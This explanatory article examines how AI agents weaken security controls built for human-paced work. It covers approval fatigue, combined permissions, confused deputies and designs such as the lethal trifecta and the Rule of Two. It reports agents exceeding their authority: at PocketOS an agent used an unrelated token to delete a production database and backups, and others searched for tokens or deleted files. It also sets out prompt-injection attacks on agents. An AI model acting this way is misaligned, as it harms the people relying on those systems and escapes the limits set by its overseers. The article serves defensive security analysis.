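# How an organisation's security changes when AI agents act across many systems at machine speed

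## Security posture and the assumption of human pace

An organisation's security posture is its ability to prevent, notice, contain and recover from harm to its systems and data, given its current controls and exposures. For most of the history of office computing, that ability has depended on people working at human speed. A clerk reads a message before acting on it, a manager approves a request, and an analyst looks into an alarm. Organisations now hand some of this work to AI agents, which read a situation, decide what to do and act in several computer systems without waiting for a person at each step. This can change the security posture even if nobody has removed a control, because many controls only work if somebody has time to look.

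The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies, and many companies follow them too. Its glossary defines *security posture* as the security status of an enterprise's networks, information and systems, based on the resources and capabilities it has to manage its defence and to react "as the situation changes". The wording comes from the US Committee on National Security Systems, and NIST repeats it with small variations in four of its guides. The definition isn't binding, and NIST warns readers not to treat glossary entries as "official" or "preferred". It is still useful, partly because it lists people first among an enterprise's resources, ahead of hardware, software and policies, and partly because it includes reacting to change, which takes time. The same staff with the same tools have a weaker posture if events start to happen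 faster than they can react.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk, divides the work into six functions. Govern and Identify concern strategy and knowing what the organisation owns. The other four are Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain how each of them bears on an incident.

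A change to a supplier's bank details shows what prevention, detection, response and recovery cover. An email says that a supplier has changed banks and wants future payments sent to a new account. A clerk reads the email, looks the supplier up in the contract store and changes the account number in the payment system. If the email is a forgery, the next payment goes to a thief. Prevention might be a rule that clerks must phone the supplier on the number in the contract before changing anything. Detection means noticing a false change that got through anyway. Response means holding the payment and shutting the thief out. Recovery means restoring the old account number and, with luck, getting the money back.

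### How a security operations team works

Prevention sometimes fails, so larger organisations often keep a team, usually called a security operations centre, to respond when it does. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* (2022), by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the team's role as limiting the damage from attacks that have already got past the preventive controls. The team works from logs, the records that each system keeps of logins, edits, messages and errors. According to David S's *To SOC or not to SOC* (2023), a central tool usually collects logs from many sources, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, sorting the urgent from the trivial and the real from the false. The analysts often work separately from the staff who run the systems, so that nobody is the only judge of their own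 work.

Suppose a thief uses a clerk's stolen password to change a supplier's bank account number. The payment system logs the change, and the login service logs that the clerk's account is in use from an unfamiliar country. Either record alone might look routine, but a rule that combines them raises an alert, and software may open a ticket automatically. An analyst picks up the ticket, calls the clerk, learns that she is at her desk and did not make the change, and starts responding to an incident.

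The team's next step depends on how serious the incident looks. Nelson and colleagues advise prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is and how recoverable the harm is, rather than by order of arrival. They use "escalation" to mean giving an incident more resources or time, and "elevation" to mean involving more senior managers, who may have to decide on something as drastic as shutting down a critical service. Containment means stopping further harm, which the team does here by disabling the clerk's account and holding the payment run.

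This process relies on people at nearly every step, by design. Because there are so many potentially harmful events, Nelson and colleagues recommend using software to filter them down to a subset "suitable for human viewing and analysis". They describe playbooks, the written procedures for an incident, as steps or tasks "for people to perform". They also allow for some automation, such as antivirus software that quarantines a malicious file or a network that isolates an infected machine. But they list automatic containment only as something to consider, while they firmly recommend that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment by hand.

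Incident response is slow, and recovery has become slower. Nelson and colleagues write that when NIST issued the previous version of its incident response guidance in 2012, organisations usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months because incidents are broader and more complex.

### Controls that expect a person

In human-paced operation, a person reads, decides and acts at each step, usually in one system at a time. Ordinary security controls closely fit this kind of work, as their wording shows.

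The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a widely used list of security controls. In its account management control, CIS asks organisations to keep an inventory of every account, with at least the person's name, username, start and stop dates, and department. It also asks them to confirm at least once a quarter that every active account is authorised. Start dates and departments are facts about employees, and a quarterly check is reasonable for staff who change jobs every few years.

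NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, follows a similar pattern. Open Security Architecture's *IA-02 Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users)* reproduces the control behind the rule of one login per person, under which an organisation should identify each user uniquely and tie that identity to any process acting on the user's behalf. The users are employees and people of similar standing, such as contractors. According to the catalogue text at Open Security Architecture, named officials should give extra scrutiny to each request for an account with administrative powers, and organisations should link account management to staff departures and transfers. In many offices that scrutiny takes the form of an approval ticket, which waits in a queue until somebody reads it.

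Monitoring also relies on human habits. NIST's guidance on unusual account use, reprinted in CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage*, gives the examples of access at odd times of day and from places that do not match an individual's normal pattern. A clerk who edits bank details at three in the morning stands out, but no hour is unusual for software that runs all night.

These controls do allow for software. NIST's list of account types includes system and service accounts alongside individual ones, and companies have run automated payment jobs for decades. The assumption that a person is acting is strongest in the detailed rules about how often to check, what counts as unusual behaviour and who gives permission.

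In 2014 Google introduced BeyondCorp, a security design that stopped trusting people merely because they were on the office network and instead checked their identity and device before letting them into an application. Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work in security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, write in *Beyond Zero* that BeyondCorp assumed that users were human, that they acted at human speed and that the application was the right boundary for trust. They call these assumptions "no longer sufficient". They are arguing for a successor that would authorise each action on each piece of data, so they have a reason to emphasise the old model's limits. But BeyondCorp was strict for its time, and an organisation that still trusts everyone inside its network is unlikely to be better prepared for agents than Google was.

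### What an agent is

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives non-binding advice to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It concentrates on agents built on large language models and covers both attacks on agents and harm from an agent's own behaviour.

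The agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret their surroundings, decide what to do and do it. The model is combined with software tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. The designer sets the goals, the permissions and the triggers, which are the conditions that start the agent working. The agent then works towards its goal without a person directing each step, and some agents can create others to handle part of a task. Each action an agent takes in another system, such as a database query or an email, is a tool call.

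Generative AI, the more familiar technology, produces text or images for a person to use. A generative tool can draft a reply to the supplier, and the clerk decides whether to send it. An agent can also send the reply and change the account number.

The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, since that may carry less risk than automating it with an agent. They argue that existing frameworks should cover agent security, without making it a separate discipline, because an agent is still software running on a network. However, they concede that governance designed for people does not always apply to agents.

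Adapting those frameworks is slow. NIST is fitting its control catalogue to AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order changed the official vocabulary. It published an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but in October it still listed the versions for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases.

By the agencies' standard, changing a supplier's bank details is a poor task for an unsupervised agent. In one of their cautionary scenarios, which comes very close to this, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and supplier correspondence, with broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, so organisations already seem to be going further than the agencies advise.

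### A person, a script and an agent

Now suppose the supplier's email is genuine but untidy. The supplier writes that its bank has merged with another, attaches a letter with the new account number, and asks the customer to use that number from the first of the month.

A clerk who receives an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details may notice that the letterhead looks slightly wrong, or remember that the same supplier changed banks in the spring. She opens the mailbox, then the contract store, then the payment system. The job takes her twenty minutes, or a day if she has to leave a message and wait for a call back. Clerks do make mistakes, and forged supplier emails are a common fraud because people believe them. But she handles only a few such changes a day, and the gaps between steps give her or a colleague time to reconsider.

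A script is a program that follows steps set in advance. It could take a form with the supplier's number in one box and the new account in another, check that both are valid and update the payment system in under a second, and it could do this thousands of times a night. It couldn't process the untidy email, because it can't work out what the merger implies, so it would stop or report an error. This rigidity also protects the organisation, because a thief can exploit a flaw in the script's checks but can't get it to skip them by sending a persuasive message.

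An agent can handle the untidy email. It can read the letter, find the contract, compare names and addresses, decide the request is in order, change the account number and write back to the supplier before the clerk would have opened the second system. It might well be more thorough than she is, since it can easily compare the letter with every earlier invoice. It is also less predictable than the script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in the surrounding information. In AWS's *Agentic security*, which partly advertises Amazon's monitoring products, Gee Rittenhouse likewise contrasts agents with the predictable systems that traditional security was built to protect.

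The most important difference may be when people exercise judgement. The clerk does so at every step. With the script, a programmer decides beforehand what it will do, and a colleague can read the code. Its speed is then fairly safe because it makes no new decisions. An agent makes its decisions while it runs. People can test it beforehand and read its logs afterwards, but unless somebody has built in a pause, nobody considers this particular letter before the money moves.

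The agent changes an organisation's security posture by combining speed, reach across systems and interpretation of context in one operator. Scripts were already fast, some of them already worked across several systems, and clerks have always interpreted what they read. The agent moves from the email to the payment system without the pauses in a person's work, and it can hold permissions in the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system at the same time. Its actions also depend on what it reads, including text from strangers, some of whom will try prompt injection, which means planting words in the material for the agent to follow as an instruction.

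## Speed: lost pauses and the limits of human approval

People who write about agents use "speed" to mean at least four things. Action time is how long a single action takes once the agent has chosen it. Action rate is the number of tool calls an agent makes per minute. The third meaning is the number of agents working at once, and the fourth is unbroken work, which is how long an agent carries on without stopping for a person.

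A short action time leaves people no chance to interrupt. A high action rate produces more records and requests than people can read. Several agents with the same instructions can make the same mistake in several places at once. An agent that works through the night makes changes while the office is empty.

Of the four, action time changes least when an agent does the work. When a clerk saves a supplier's new account number, the payment system updates in under a second, as it does for an agent. She spends her twenty minutes on the steps before that, such as finding the contract, comparing the letterhead and deciding whether to phone.

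### How fast agents work

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification for software that checks each action before an agent carries it out. Errico writes that agents make "hundreds of tool calls per minute", far more than people can review as they happen, and cites *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) for the number. The survey describes how memory, planning and tool use create new risks, but it gives no rate of tool calls, so it doesn't support the figure, though the figure may still be right.

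A rate of 200 calls a minute is more plausible for a group of agents than for one. Su and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop in which the model reads its input and picks an action, a tool carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model. If each turn of the loop took five seconds, which is only a guess, one agent would make 12 calls a minute and 17 agents would make about 200. An agent that sends many calls at once without waiting for results could go much faster.

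Other writers assume far lower rates. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* repeats a calculation in which 50 agents make 20 tool calls an hour each. An agent making 200 calls a minute would be 600 times as fast as one of these agents. Neither figure is a measurement, so an organisation planning around its agents' action rate would do better to count the calls in its own logs.

The evidence on how long agents work without a pause is better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in a single turn. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Typical turns are much shorter. Some companies now leave agents running for far longer than 45 minutes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the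 default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning.

The damage an agent does per minute doesn't depend only on how many calls it makes. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives a more exact time but adds "allegedly". The rate would be about 466 files a second, but this needn't have taken hundreds of tool calls, since one command can delete a whole folder.

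The number of agents can also rise without anyone deciding to add more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a scenario in which a small flaw makes a group of agents replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear tasks. Their tool calls and messages multiply until they strain the underlying systems.

### Pauses as unwritten controls

Much of the protection in human-paced work came from unplanned pauses, such as when the contract store was slow to load or a colleague stopped by with a question. An organisation can lose these pauses without noticing because it never recorded them as security controls.

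The simplest pause is hesitation. A clerk types the supplier's new account number, looks at it again before saving, and sees that the bank is in a country where the supplier has no office. A hand-off brings in someone who hasn't already made up their mind. The colleague who releases the payments never read the email, so the change has to make sense to him on its own. Someone at the next desk may also glance over and happen to know that the supplier rang yesterday and didn't mention a new bank.

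Pauses also limit how far a mistake can spread. A clerk who wrongly believes that a bank merger affects all her suppliers might change four of their records before lunch, and by then one supplier may have called to complain. An agent with the same wrong belief could change every supplier's record before anyone opens the first one.

Some hand-offs are formal, such as the rule at many companies that one person enters a payment and another releases it. Such a rule can still work when agents are used, but only if the organisation keeps two separate decision-makers. If the same agent prepares and releases the payment under two different accounts, the records will show two steps even though nobody else checked the payment.

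Losing these pauses does harm, but the harm is hard to measure and easy to overstate. People often rush, and a pause only helps someone who uses it to think. The best-known agent accident of 2026 shows how easily people can blame speed for other faults.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

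According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch (a problem with login details) and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it could also delete storage.

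The agent then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier, and Railway's system carried it out at once. The volume held both the production database and the volume's own backups, so all of it was deleted. Crane says this took nine seconds. There was no confirmation step and no warning that the volume contained production data.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored its service from its newest usable backup, which was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

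Accounts of the case often mention 30 hours, but it isn't always clear what this measures. In Crane's post, it is the time since the deletion, during which Railway had given no definite answer on whether it could recover the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text in a public incident database, calls this a "30-hour outage". But Crane also writes in his post that his customers were operating again, with large gaps in their data. "About 30 hours of disruption" is a fair description, as long as readers don't take it for a measured outage.

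Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) had treated the most recent months of data as permanently lost. Railway turned out to keep separate off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure.

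In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms the central facts: the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine, the token had access to the whole account, and the request deleted the volume immediately. The evidence for the staging task, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds comes mainly from Crane. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

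It is even less certain why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model can write a convincing explanation after the fact whether or not it matches what led to the action, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution for this reason. Many reports nonetheless call the agent's answer a confession.

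### How much of it was speed

A person could also have sent the same request within nine seconds, and somebody seems to have sent it eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on Railway's support forum after trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April. The user had meant to delete one of them with `volumeDelete` but deleted the wrong one, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the user had deleted the volume from Railway's web dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to reverse it.

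In the PocketOS case, if the token had only been able to manage domains, Railway would have refused the request, however fast the agent sent it. If the 48-hour delay had also covered requests sent by software, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. If the agent had instead taken an hour over each step, the database would probably still have been deleted, but later in the day, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone was watching.

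It is harder to judge whether a confirmation step would have helped. A prompt to type the volume's name might well have stopped a person, but an agent can type the name too. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner.

Speed did play some part. A person who hit the login problem would have had to hunt for a token, and might have felt uneasy about using one from an unrelated file, or asked a colleague first. The agent went from the problem to the deletion without any such pause. This lost pause has little to do with action rate, since the damage took one call. It may not even be mainly about pace, because an agent that goes looking for other tokens is doing something its user never authorised, even if it does so slowly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behaviour inside the company,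 where an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking.

On this evidence, most of the harm at PocketOS came from the overbroad token and the immediate deletion. The agent's bad judgement explains why it happened that day, and speed mattered much less than any of these.

The deletion of 48,000 files is a better example of speed doing damage, because a developer could have stopped the agent partway through, which was impossible at PocketOS. If the deletions came at a steady pace, a developer who noticed after ten seconds and stopped the agent would have saved more than 43,000 files.

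### What one reviewer can handle

The obvious way to restore a pause is to have the agent show a person what it is about to do and wait for a yes or no before acting. But people may receive far too many of these requests.

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each request can clear 120 an hour without breaks. Suppose a company's agents together make 200 tool calls a minute, the low end of Errico's "hundreds". That is 12,000 calls an hour, and reviewing them all would take 100 people. The company will have to send only a small share of calls for approval and let the rest through.

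That share has to be below 1%, because 1% of 12,000 is 120. A share just below 1% is still too high, because delays grow sharply as requests approach 120 an hour. In a simple queue model, requests arrive at random and review times vary at random around an average of 30 seconds. The mean delay in hours, including the review itself, is then 1 / (120 − *λ*), where *λ* is the number of requests per hour.

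| Share of calls sent for approval | Requests per hour | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 30 | 40 seconds |
| 0.5% | 60 | 1 minute |
| 0.9% | 108 | 5 minutes |
| 0.99% | 118.8 | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 120 | grows without limit |

The delay climbs steeply as the reviewer nears full capacity because requests come in bunches. A reviewer who is busy half the time can catch up after a bunch, but one who is busy 99% of the time rarely can. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing even though requests arrive, on average, no faster than she can handle them. Going from 0.5% to 0.9% nearly doubles her work and makes the wait five times as long.

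The model is crude. Agents' requests probably bunch together more than random ones, which would make the delays worse. But if each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow forever, because a waiting agent can't send another request. Instead, agents sit idle and managers ask the reviewer to hurry. Errico's specification recommends refusing a request if nobody answers in time, and it caps the number of actions on hold because the case is unclear. Under those rules, an overworked reviewer leads to unfinished work, which is usually better than unsafe approvals.

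The time per request matters as much as the number of calls. In the calculation that HackerNoon repeats, the 50 agents make 1,000 calls an hour, a tenth of them go to a person, and the resulting 100 requests need more than three full-time reviewers. That implies nearly two minutes per request. At 30 seconds each, one person could barely keep up, with a mean delay of three minutes. But 30 seconds is little time to judge whether a deletion is safe, and a company can always make its staffing look sufficient by assuming that its reviewers read faster.

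### What people do with the requests

The queue model also assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the hundredth request as with the first. There is some evidence on this, mostly from Anthropic. Claude Code used to prompt users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so the rise may not mean much.

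If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic tested whether people catch the harmful ones. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

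Only about 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, and this fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after answering too many requests. But part of the drop might be because the late group was less careful from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

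Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. It reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Developers might take more care with their own projects, though the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful too. The 13.6% figure would have to be a very large underestimate for the true rate to be one that an organisation could rely on.

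Many users have already stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, drawing on Anthropic's earlier data, reports that new users use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic describes the change as a gradual build-up of trust, but fatigue could explain it just as well, and usage figures alone don't show which is the cause.

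Most of the proposed explanations are familiar from older kinds of automation. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine even when it is wrong, and the strain of watching a busy system that rarely fails. It adds that people may come to assume that the agent has taken over the job of approving. The problem can also be organisational, when a reviewer has to sign off but has no real power to change anything. Errico makes a similar claim about overload, prefaced by "studies show", but cites a magazine article. Anthropic's experiment, despite its limits, is much stronger evidence.

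### Keeping approval for the actions that matter

Defenders of human approval can reasonably reply that people should approve only actions that are irreversible or have a large impact, not every file edit. If those actions are rare, the reviewer will have the time and attention to judge them properly.

Anthropic's figures lend this some support. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting plans because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger, but they seem to be reading them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on. The number of interruptions also looks manageable. Cursor, the company behind the coding tool that PocketOS used, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats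 under its automatic review.

It is harder to know beforehand which actions those are. Some are easy to list. Errico would forbid an agent to ever drop a production database, and few companies would object. But `volumeDelete` is routine when the volume holds test data and a disaster when it holds the only copy of a customer's bookings. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which a reviewer with 30 seconds would have had to look up. If she had assumed, as the agent apparently did, that a task in staging could only affect staging, she would have approved the request.

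Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how the agent carries it out. Until that week, a Railway volume deleted from the dashboard could be recovered for two days, but the same deletion sent by software took effect immediately. A list that marked volume deletion as reversible would have been correct for employees using the dashboard but wrong for the agent.

Vague instructions make this worse. Su and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to free up disk space by cleaning the logs. It deleted the entire system log folder, including records the machine needed, and left the machine unstable. Anthropic's internal incident log has a milder case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may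 have meant only the ones on their own computer. Both requests sounded like housekeeping, so a filter for dangerous requests would probably have let them through. The check has to examine the action itself and what it will affect.

Some actions become irreversible only after a while. A clerk or an agent can change a supplier's account number back before the next payment run, but after the run the money may be in a thief's account, and correcting the number won't recover it. A company that classed account changes as reversible would be right only until the payment run. It might make more sense to ask for approval just before the run, when a person can review all the changed accounts together and still stop the payments.

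An organisation will misjudge some actions whatever list it uses, so it also needs protection that doesn't depend on the list. Railway's dashboard already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours. Abdelwahab had earlier described how the software marks a volume for deletion and schedules the deletion for later. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to deletions requested by software. This restores the old kind of pause as an explicit rule, which applies even when neither the agent nor the reviewer realises that the volume matters.

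## Reach: permissions that combine across systems

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change with the permissions it holds or can find. At PocketOS, that reach included the live database, because the agent could read a file that held a powerful token. Companies usually grant access one system at a time, so they seldom approve an agent's reach as a whole. The person who approves each request may know that system well but know very little about the others.

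Suppose a company wants an agent to handle emails from customers returning goods. The agent needs to read the support mailbox, and the mailbox's owner agrees because reading changes nothing. It needs to read customer records, and the database's owner agrees because support staff can already read them and the agent can't alter them. It also needs to post bookings to a courier's website, and the shipping manager agrees because a booking contains little more than an address.

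Then a stranger writes to the support mailbox to ask for a collection and, further down the email, tells the agent to look up the company's 50 largest customers and list them in the booking's notes. If the agent does this, the courier's website sends a confirmation, including the notes, to the email address on the booking, which is the stranger's. Each manager was right about their own system, but together the permissions mean that a stranger's email could cause a data leak.

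OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends reviewing an agent's capabilities in combination as well as alone. It warns about pairing access to sensitive data with the ability to send information outside the organisation, and about pairing a shell, which runs typed commands, with unrestricted internet access. It also notes that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but a disclosure can't always be undone. The database's owner was therefore too easily reassured by the agent's read-only access.

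### Counting the paths

An agent connected to *n* systems can in principle take data from any of them and put it into any other. Each of the *n* sources has *n* − 1 possible destinations, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Three systems have 6 pairs and ten have 90. Connecting an eleventh adds 20 more, although the company probably sees it as a single request.

This is an upper bound because it assumes the agent can both read and write in every system. If it can read *r* systems, write to *w* and do both in *b*, it has *rw* − *b* pairs. The returns agent reads two systems and writes to a third, so it has 2 pairs instead of 6. An agent that reads ten systems and writes to three of them has 27 instead of 90. Many of these pairs will be harmless, such as one that lets the agent copy a tracking number into a customer's record.

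But the bound only covers direct moves between two known systems. The stranger's attack uses three systems. The instruction arrives through the mailbox, and the data comes from the database and leaves through the courier's website. Ten systems have 720 ordered triples. One system can also be enough for a leak, since an agent that can read and send email can forward a private message to a stranger. The company may also miscount *n*, as PocketOS did when a file on a developer's machine gave access to its storage.

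The formula shows how quickly the possibilities outgrow a review of single permissions, but it is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI suggests a better one, the "maximum completed effect", defined as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. For the returns agent, this is leaking every customer record it can look up. If the courier's website accepted only an address and a parcel size, the agent would still have the same three permissions and the same two pairs, but it could leak much less.

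Dividing the work also helps. Two agents with five systems each have 40 pairs in total, less than half as many as one agent with all ten. This only works if the agents can't pass data or instructions to each other.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Programmers ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, collected statistics on how people used the programming language. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so it could save these statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing file.

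Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". It had the user's authority for writing debugging output and its own for writing statistics, and it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. He says the debugging code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission. The shipping manager in the returns example is in a similar position, because bookings were harmless until the agent could also read customer records.

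A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority and has induced the program to do so. An agent has ambient authority when it acts with all its user's permissions, whether or not the task needs them. Agents that run under an employee's own login usually have ambient authority.

Ambient authority is a way of holding permissions, and it can lead to damage even when nobody deceives the agent. The PocketOS agent had something close to ambient authority because it could use whatever it found on the developer's machine, and no outsider tricked it. A confused deputy doesn't need to borrow anyone's login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it should see only those of the person asking. If a junior employee gets it to reveal the chief executive's appointments, the bot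 has misused its own permissions.

The two often occur together, because an agent with all its user's permissions has more to offer anyone who can deceive it.

Tymshare first tried letting the compiler declare which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit their holder to use it. If the user has to hand over a capability for the output file, knowing the billing file's name is not enough to direct output there. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's paper, shows a modern version in which a separate program opens the debugging file and passes only the open file to the compiler.

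For the returns agent, ordinary software could look up the customer who sent the email and give the agent only that customer's record. A stranger could then steal very little. But someone has to know beforehand which records the task needs, and companies often use agents because they don't know this.

### The procurement agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate a confused deputy with a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access. The organisation grants this access to avoid friction and checks it only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.

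An attacker then compromises a tool that the agent uses but nobody had considered a serious risk, and gains the agent's excessive privileges through it. The attacker can use carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Permission to edit contracts is especially dangerous when combined with permission to approve payments. In many companies, someone can check a payment against the price agreed in the contract. An attacker with both permissions can change the contract to match a fraudulent payment, leaving no mismatch for an accountant to find.

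The agent's influence also grew without anyone giving it a new permission. Once other agents trusted its output, whoever controlled it could affect systems it had no access to. A yearly review of its permissions would miss this, because the permissions would not have changed. More generally, the agencies say that if agent A fully trusts agent B, anyone who compromises B can affect A too.

The agencies invented this scenario, so it shows how such an attack could work, but not how often one happens. It also mixes two kinds of attack. An attacker who gets an agent to act through crafted requests makes it a confused deputy, while one who takes over the agent's tool and inherits its privileges is doing something closer to stealing a key. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

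### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Since reviewing every combination of permissions is impractical, some security writers propose ruling out the worst one. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

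His reasoning starts from the fact that language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell who those instructions came from, so anyone who can get text in front of the agent may be able to direct it. To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has an outside channel through which to send the data. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, whatever the model does.

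Willison gives a real example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's connector for AI agents could read both private projects and public issue reports, which anyone can write. It could then create a pull request (a proposed code change) that exposed the private data. The connector was a single tool, so a rule that covered only combinations of tools would not have applied to it.

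He is also sceptical of products that try to filter out malicious instructions, and says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once, and one who made 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers can learn from their failures.

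Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something, such as a record or file, so Meta's rule is broader than Willison's, which is about data theft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work on its own and needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

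The rule's drawbacks are easiest to see in Meta's own example, an agent that manages someone's email. Its owner could let it read messages only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't handle a first enquiry from a new customer. The owner could cut it off from private data, but then it couldn't read the inbox. The remaining option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In a busy company, that person might again end up approving almost everything.

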